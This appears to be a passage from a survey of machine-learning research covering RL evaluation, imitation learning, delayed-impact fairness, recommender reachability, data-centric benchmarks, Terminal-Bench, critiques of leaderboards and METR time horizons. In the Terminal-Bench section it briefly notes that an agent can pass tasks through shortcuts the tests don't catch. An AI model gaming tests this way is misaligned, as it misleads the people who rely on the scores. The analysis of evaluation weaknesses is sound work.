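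Random search matched or beat the leading methods on most of the comparisons. It reached an average reward of 11,600 on the humanoid task, the highest the researchers had found in the literature, and used at most a fifteenth of the computation of the fastest competitor. It did worse on the half cheetah task, where it scored 5,024 and a method called Soft Actor-Critic scored about 11,500.

*Exploration in Action Space* (2020) offers one reason for the success. Most methods explore by adding noise to every action, so the number of dimensions they search grows with the length of the run. In one example they had to search 6,000 dimensions, while a search over the policy's parameters had only 17.

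The more lasting findings were about evaluation. Papers typically reported three to six runs, each with a different random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Because random search took so little computation, Mania and colleagues could use 100 seeds. It succeeded about 70 percent of the time on five of the six tasks but only 20 percent on the sixth, a two-legged walker. At that rate, a researcher who tried only three seeds on the walker would see three failures about half the time, and might conclude that the method never works on that task. On some seeds the humanoid learned to hop on one leg or walk backwards.

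The scores were also questionable. The humanoid earned 5 points for every step it stayed upright, so it could score almost 5,000 by standing still for 1,000 steps. Earlier papers had set the threshold for solving the task at 2,500 or 5,280.

Researchers also reported how many trial runs a method needed to reach a target score but left out the runs they had spent tuning it on the same task, a problem similar to the reuse of image test sets. Mania and colleagues showed how much this could matter with their own random search method. Discarding weak directions cut the runs needed on the walker from 89,600 to 24,000, a large apparent gain from adding one more setting to tune. They recommended tuning and testing on separate problems, using many seeds, and trying simple baselines first. They also ran such a test of their own method on an LQR problem, where it needed orders of magnitude more data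 than estimating the system and applying certainty equivalence.

### From linear systems to robots

The guarantees above all depend on a linear state equation, which real robots often violate. A foot hitting the floor changes the dynamics abruptly, and a camera supplies pictures instead of positions and speeds. One response is to use linear models only near a path the robot is already following, as Simchowitz, Tu and others did in a 2023 paper on controlling nonlinear systems. Planning with a model also remains useful on real machines. Tu's *Research statement* describes trajax, a software library that has let robots replan in real time while catching objects in flight.

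But according to *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026), large-scale robot control now relies mainly on imitation, in which a network learns to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that this can go wrong even in a system where disturbances fade quickly. If the learned policy is smooth and deterministic, its error when it runs can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

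Errors can compound even in a simple system. Suppose the system halves any disturbance at each step, and the expert does nothing to correct it. The demonstrations stay near the target, so they contain little information about how to respond away from it. The network might learn to push in the same direction as the disturbance, with 0.7 times its size. The disturbance would then grow by 20 percent a step and be about 9,000 times as large after 50 steps, a distribution shift caused by the policy itself.

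The theorem covers every algorithm that learns only from expert data, unless the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states or the policy is more complicated, for example because it uses past states or state-dependent randomness. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, including Simchowitz and Matni, 2025) analyzes two common robotics tricks that fit these exceptions. In action chunking, the robot commits to a sequence of actions before observing again. During that sequence, the system's own stability shrinks the disturbance, and the policy can't feed its mistakes back in. The other trick is to add noise to some demonstrations, so that the training data include the expert's recoveries. Simchowitz and Foster's LQR result uses noise in a similar way, to reveal what a good controller's ordinary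 behavior doesn't show.

The guarantee for chunking requires a system that is stable without feedback, which a robot balancing on two legs generally isn't. These theorems explain why certain methods fail or work, but an engineer can't use them to calculate how many demonstrations a particular humanoid needs. The LQR bounds were at least an attempt at that kind of estimate.

*Much Ado About Noising* (2025), which Simchowitz co-wrote, is more like the random search study. Many robots now choose their actions with generative models, the kind of network that also produces images. The researchers removed parts of these systems one at a time to see which mattered. They did not find multiple good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. A natural explanation for the models' success, that they can represent several such options, requires these to be present.

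Tu's work includes a 2025 paper on provably stable controllers that use a learned, compressed description of the state. A Toyota Research Institute grant funds Tu's research from 2026 to 2028 on calibrated off-policy evaluation for large robot models, which means using data collected by other policies to estimate how well a policy would perform.

### Fairness when decisions change people

A bank that approves loans is also part of a feedback loop. Borrowers who repay raise their credit scores and those who default lower them, so the bank's lending rule affects who qualifies later. Most research on fairness had ignored this and compared groups at a single moment. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Liu, Dean and colleagues modeled one round of the loop.

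In their model, a share $\pi(x)$ of a group has credit score $x$, and the bank lends to a fraction $\tau(x)$ of them. A borrower repays with probability $\rho(x)$. The researchers assumed that repaying adds 75 points to a score and defaulting removes 150, so the expected change for a borrower is

$$\Delta(x) = 75\,\rho(x) - 150\,(1-\rho(x))$$

and the change in the group's average score is

$$\Delta\mu = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\tau(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

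A loan improves a borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. In one of the paper's cases, a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, so the bank profits only when the chance is above 80 percent. People whose chance of repayment falls between the two figures would benefit from a loan that the bank doesn't want to make.

In one example, 20 percent of people in a disadvantaged group have a 0.9 chance of repaying a loan, 30 percent have a 0.7 chance and 50 percent have a 0.4 chance. A loan changes their expected scores by +52.5, +7.5 and −60 points, respectively. In the rest of the population, 80 percent have a 0.9 chance of repaying and 20 percent have a 0.4 chance. A bank maximizes profit, either without constraints or under one of two fairness constraints. Demographic parity requires it to lend to the same share of each group. Equal opportunity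 requires it to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay.

| Bank's rule | Group's share of the population | Share of group given loans | Change in group's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Any | 20% | +10.5 |
| Demographic parity | 30% | 50% | +12.75 |
| Demographic parity | 18% | 80% | −5.25 |
| Equal opportunity | 18% | 50% | +12.75 |

Demographic parity helps the group when it is 30 percent of the population and harms it when it is 18 percent. When the group is small, the bank would rather make bad loans to its members than turn away profitable customers elsewhere. Liu and colleagues proved that this can happen generally, and that either constraint can raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Equal opportunity is not always the safer choice, because in some settings it leads the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group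 than it would with no constraint.

They also ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with a population of 18 percent black and 82 percent white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered black borrowers' average score, while equal opportunity did not. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank lent so cautiously that neither constraint raised lending to a harmful level.

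Fairness constraints that push a bank to lend more to a group are more likely to help if the bank underestimates how often that group repays, because it is then lending too little. The model assumes that a refused applicant's score doesn't change on average, so being turned away never directly hurts anyone. It follows only the average score over one round, and the 75 and 150 points are assumptions. The paper does establish that nobody can tell whether a constraint helps without a model of what happens next. Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender with a good model could aim directly for the largest improvement in the group's scores, subject to a limit on lost profit.

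The paper won a best paper award at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning, according to Simchowitz's publication list. Other researchers developed algorithms to address the problem it identified. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that keeps the probability of returning a rule with unfair long-term effects below a level the user chooses. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods that treat fairness as a reinforcement learning problem, with the estimated delayed impact as a reward.

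In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Hardt, Miller, Schmidt and Frances Ding proposed replacing UCI Adult, a 1994 income dataset widely used in fairness research, with larger datasets from recent US census surveys.

### What a recommender's users can reach

Recht took part in the group's work on recommendation systems. These systems predict how much each person will like each item, show the items with the highest predictions, and learn from the person's response. Measuring their accuracy on past ratings doesn't show whether people could find something different if they wanted to.

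Suppose a system describes films by action and romance. One film scores 10 for action and 0 for romance, another scores 0 for action and 10 for romance, and a third scores 4 for both. The system gives each viewer two weights that add up to 1 and ranks films by their weighted scores. The third film always gets 4. One of the two weights is always at least a half, so one of the other films always gets at least 5. The third film therefore never ranks first for any viewer, whatever ratings they give.

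In *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, Mihaela Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021) developed a measure of reachability for systems that choose partly at random. For each user and item, they compute the highest probability of recommendation that the user could achieve by changing the ratings they control. Because this is an upper limit, it requires few assumptions about how people behave. They found that reachability can be uneven across users and items but need not conflict with accuracy.

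Dean's later work models people who can leave one service for another. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2024), by Dean, Curmei and colleagues, considers several competing services. People move toward the service that works best for them, and each service retrains on the users it has. The only stable outcomes are segmented, with each group of similar users on a single service. Earlier research had shown that when there is only one service, retraining can lead it to neglect a minority until its members leave. With several services, the same short-sighted retraining can lead to better results overall, because a group that one service neglects can go to another.

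## Datasets, agent benchmarks and doubts about leaderboards

In the image experiments, Schmidt and Shankar changed the test data but not the models. Both later worked on changing the training data, and Schmidt also helped build a benchmark for AI agents. Recht drew a more sceptical lesson, arguing in March 2026 that no leaderboard (a public ranking of models by score) would show what generative AI is worth.

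### Competitions to build the best dataset

Schmidt and Shankar became interested in training data because they had found, with Taori and others, that only larger and more varied data made image models even slightly more robust across several natural shifts. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which learns by matching pictures with captions. It lost far less accuracy on shifted data than ordinary classifiers did, but its designers had changed several things at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, including Shankar and Schmidt, tested the possible explanations separately. For example, they trained models on ImageNet pictures paired with their original Flickr captions, which added language without changing the pictures. This made little difference to robustness, and most of CLIP's advantage came from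 the variety of its training data.

OpenAI kept that data private. LAION-5B (2022), by Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, again including Schmidt, gave outside researchers 5.85 billion picture-caption pairs. Because the dataset was public, people could also check it for problems. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse, which accuracy scores for models trained on it could not have revealed. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version the next year.

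*DataComp* (2023), by Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, including Shankar and Schmidt, is a benchmark that fixes the model and lets researchers change the data, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Entrants receive 12.8 billion picture-caption pairs from the web and choose which to keep, or bring their own. The organizers' code then trains a CLIP model with a fixed design and amount of computation, and scores it on 38 test sets, including ImageNetV2. A clear difference between two entries' scores must therefore come from their data.

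The organizers' best filter kept 1.4 billion pairs, about a ninth of the pool. Training always lasted 12.8 billion examples, so the model saw each pair about nine times. The model scored 79.2 percent on ImageNet, 3.7 points more than OpenAI's CLIP model of the same size trained with the same computation. Filters that worked well in small versions of the competition, which needed little computation, mostly worked well in large ones, so a university laboratory could usefully take part.

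*DataComp-LM* (2024), by Li, Fang and colleagues including Shankar and Schmidt, applies the idea to language models. It starts from 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text and scores models on 53 tasks. The best recipe used a simple classifier to keep the tenth of the documents most similar to its examples of good text, which were answers to instructions and popular posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on the resulting data scored 64 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. It beat the best earlier model with open training data by 6.6 points, using 40 percent less computation.

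Entrants in both competitions still make choices based on test scores, as developers of image classifiers did. A filter that selects for clear answers to questions may raise an exam score partly because the selected text resembles the exam. The improvement on the 53 tasks is real, but it might not extend to uses the tasks don't represent.

*OpenThoughts* (2025), by Guha, Marten and colleagues, including Schmidt, studied the worked solutions from which smaller models learn to reason. In more than 1,000 controlled experiments, they found that solutions from the model QwQ-32B made better training data than those from DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on the target tests.

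### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench tests AI agents that work by typing commands into a computer's terminal. Schmidt co-wrote its main paper with Merrill, Shaw and colleagues (2026). Each task has a written instruction, an isolated computer environment, a set of automatic tests, and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).

For example, a task might be to set up a web server that publishes any file a user uploads. The agent installs software, edits settings and reads error messages until it decides it has finished. The tests then upload a file and check whether it appears on the web page. The agent can pass with an unusual method, or with a shortcut that the tests don't catch.

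An agent's score is its resolution rate, the share of tasks it completes. In May 2025 Anthropic reported 43.2 percent for Claude Opus 4 on the first version of Terminal-Bench. Version 2.0, announced that November, was harder and better checked. It had 89 tasks, and Merrill and colleagues reported that the best agents scored below 65 percent. On version 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4 percent and Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8, according to Terminal-Bench. These scores are lower because the tasks are harder, not because agents got worse. Frequent new versions make it harder to saturate or memorize the benchmark, but they also make it a poor record of progress over time.

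Rankings may hold up better. Terminal-Bench-Science, a Stanford-led offshoot of Terminal-Bench, has 70 tasks drawn from scientists' own work. Claude Opus 5 leads with 30 percent, and four other models have scores on both benchmarks.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 22.4% | −12.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 33.8% | 21.4% | −12.4 |
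| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.1% | 10.5% | −10.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20.8% | 8.6% | −12.2 |

The models rank in the same order and their scores drop by nearly equal amounts, much as on ImageNet. But four models from two companies are far too few to establish a linear trend, and two of the gaps between adjacent models are tiny.

Small task sets are a more serious weakness. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, whereas Roelofs and colleagues suggested at least 10,000 test examples. If the 66 were a random sample of the work people want done, the 95 percent margin of error for an agent that completes a third of them could be as large as 11 percentage points either way. Comparisons between two agents are more precise because both face the same tasks. Snorkel AI's published margins cover only the variation between runs. Running the agent more times would narrow those margins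 but wouldn't measure how it would do on a different 66 tasks.

The benchmark's public data also includes a marker string meant to keep it out of training, which works only if developers choose to exclude the data. Some of the companies on the leaderboard help pay for it. According to Marten, who also worked on OpenThoughts, in *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and SpaceX AI all gave grants for the leaderboard experiments. The contributors to version 4.0 include Karl Krauth, presumably the Krauth who worked with Miller on SQuAD. The Berkeley experiments and Terminal-Bench are therefore directly linked by the people who worked on them, whatever their individual views on where AI is heading.

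### Recht's case against leaderboards

In 2025 Recht taught a course on evaluation with Deb Raji, a researcher known for audits of commercial face-recognition systems. They adapted a definition of evaluation from Peter Rossi, a sociologist who studied how to tell whether social programmes work. Their version, given in Recht's *Benchmarking Culture* (2026), is that evaluation measures "the difference between articulated expectations of a system and its actual performance".

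Recht accepts the definition but thinks it has an odd result once people insist on numbers. Suppose a hospital buys software to write up doctors' notes, expecting it to save time without leaving out anything important. The vendor and the departments want a fair test, so the hospital counts omissions. Patients differ, so it averages the count over many notes. Once everyone knows the measure, the vendor tunes the software to score better on it. The hospital wanted to know whether the software was good, but it ends up asking how well the average on past notes predicts the average on future ones.

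Machine learning is meant to solve this problem. Recht writes that it is "practically optimal by definition" when evaluation is set up this way. In the hospital example, the average can be good even when an omission endangers one patient.

Recht sees some value in benchmarks. He credits the ImageNet competition with the field's adoption of neural networks and notes that success in a protein-folding competition led to a Nobel Prize. He also warns critics against writing papers that claim AI can't do something, because somebody will soon change the rules slightly and do it.

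Recht criticizes how evaluation changed when developers moved from particular datasets to claims of general ability. OpenAI evaluated GPT-2 with fairly standard tests, he writes, but promoted GPT-4 with results from exams designed for people. He argues that because these models are now consumer products, customers will judge them by deciding whether to pay for them, and "No leaderboard will help us do that."

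Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected 231 benchmarks from developers' announcements of 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2 percent were each used by only one developer, and 38.5 percent appeared in a single release. The stable ImageNet rankings came from running every model on the same pictures. Readers can't make that kind of comparison when each company chooses its own tests, though a few benchmarks, such as GPQA Diamond, were widely used. The study covered public announcements but not technical documentation, so its results describe marketing better than they describe everything companies measure.

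Sales are a doubtful replacement for leaderboards. A company may buy an agent because of the leaderboard Recht distrusts, or because its managers fear falling behind. Sales are also weak evidence about harm to people who never chose the product, such as a patient whose hospital bought it.

Raji may have influenced Recht here as much as he influenced her. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues had already argued that no limited dataset can represent general ability. The course Raji and Recht taught shows that they exchanged ideas, but not who started the exchange.

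### Collecting reports of harm

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), by Jessica Dai, Paula Gradu, Raji and Recht, presents a more practical alternative. It uses complaints that people make after a system is in use to check whether some group is being harmed unusually often.

Let $\mu_G^0$ be group $G$'s share of everyone the system affects, and $\mu_G$ its share of the people who report harm. The test looks for evidence that

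$$\mu_G > \beta\,\mu_G^0$$

where $\beta$ sets how large an excess should raise an alarm. One way to run it is as a bet. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money, $W_0 = 1$, and after each report updates it:

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\left[1 + \lambda\,(g_t - \beta\,\mu_G^0)\right]$$

Here $g_t$ is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If there is no excess, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. The tester can therefore check after every report without raising the false alarm rate.

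Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of users, $\beta$ is 1.5 and $\lambda$ is 1. Each report from the group multiplies the money by 1.85, and any other report multiplies it by 0.85. If the group files 30 percent of reports, the money typically passes 20 after about 42 reports. To watch 100 groups at once, the tester would wait for the money to pass 2,000 instead, which takes about 107 reports.

Some groups report harm more readily than others, so a group's share of reports can exceed its share of harm. The choice of $\beta$ can allow for this. If harmed members of the group are at most 1.5 times as likely to report as harmed people generally, and all reports are genuine, a share above the 1.5 threshold still means that the group suffers more harm than average.

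Dai and colleagues tried the method on mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects. In both cases it found groups already known to suffer disproportionate harm, using only a fraction of the data originally used to identify them.

The method is still statistical, with a threshold and an error rate, so Recht hasn't avoided quantification. But the evidence comes from affected people instead of a test set assembled beforehand. The method only detects differences between groups, so it would never flag a system that harmed everyone equally.

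### Hardt's repairs

Moritz Hardt, who wrote the textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* with Recht, has more hope for benchmarks. Hardt's 2026 book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, covers objections to them that include gaming, overfitting, bias and the exploitation of poorly paid data labelers. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to the magazine's summary of his view, they are fundamentally broken "but not unfixable".

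If one developer has trained its model heavily on exam-style questions and another hasn't, the difference in their scores reflects practice as well as ability. One way to correct for this is to give every model the same training on a benchmark's practice examples before testing it, as Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt did in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025). Across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, this made the rankings from different benchmarks agree much more often.

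This compares models' potential more fairly. It is less useful to customers, who buy a model as the developer prepared it, and it requires access that companies may not grant. It also doesn't address Recht's doubt, since two benchmarks can rank models identically without showing whether any of them is worth paying for.

### Measuring agents by human time

Recht also mocks nonprofits that claim to measure "the power of coding agents" with objective statistics. He names none, but the description fits METR, an evaluation organization in Berkeley. METR's work is a useful test of his claim because it comes from outside his group.

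METR times skilled people on software tasks and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. It originally assumed that a model's chance $p$ of completing a task that takes a person $t$ minutes follows

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to each model's results. The model's time horizon is the $t$ at which $p$ is one half. GPT-4's was about 4 minutes.

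In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analyzed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Sharing a campus and a subject with Recht doesn't show that he influenced them. They replaced $\log_2 t$, where $t$ is the time a task takes a person, with a flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both appear as the same tenfold increase on METR's chart.

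Outside that range the relationship was close to a straight line, and human time predicted difficulty well overall. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, the results, after rescaling, were almost identical to METR's. The chart may therefore be a better record of general ability on these tasks than of time.

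They assumed that the tasks represent real work and that METR had measured human time well. METR used an expert's estimate for 29 percent of the tasks because it had too few valid human attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

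The choice of tasks matters too. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the margins of error overlap. By then the newest models were failing relatively few of the tasks, so METR needed harder ones. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added tasks estimated to take people far longer and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian, who used the older tasks, warned that longer ones might not follow the same line, so the new horizons need the same check.

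Recht's remark about coding agents is too dismissive, because METR's method predicts fairly well which tasks an agent will complete, and the growth it found has held up in two independent re-analyses. Recht's claim about value holds up better. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with company data on AI's use in real work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that difference may come from how each source defines a task and judges success, but it is too large for a buyer to ignore.

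METR's November update also included work that automatic tests can't score. Models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.
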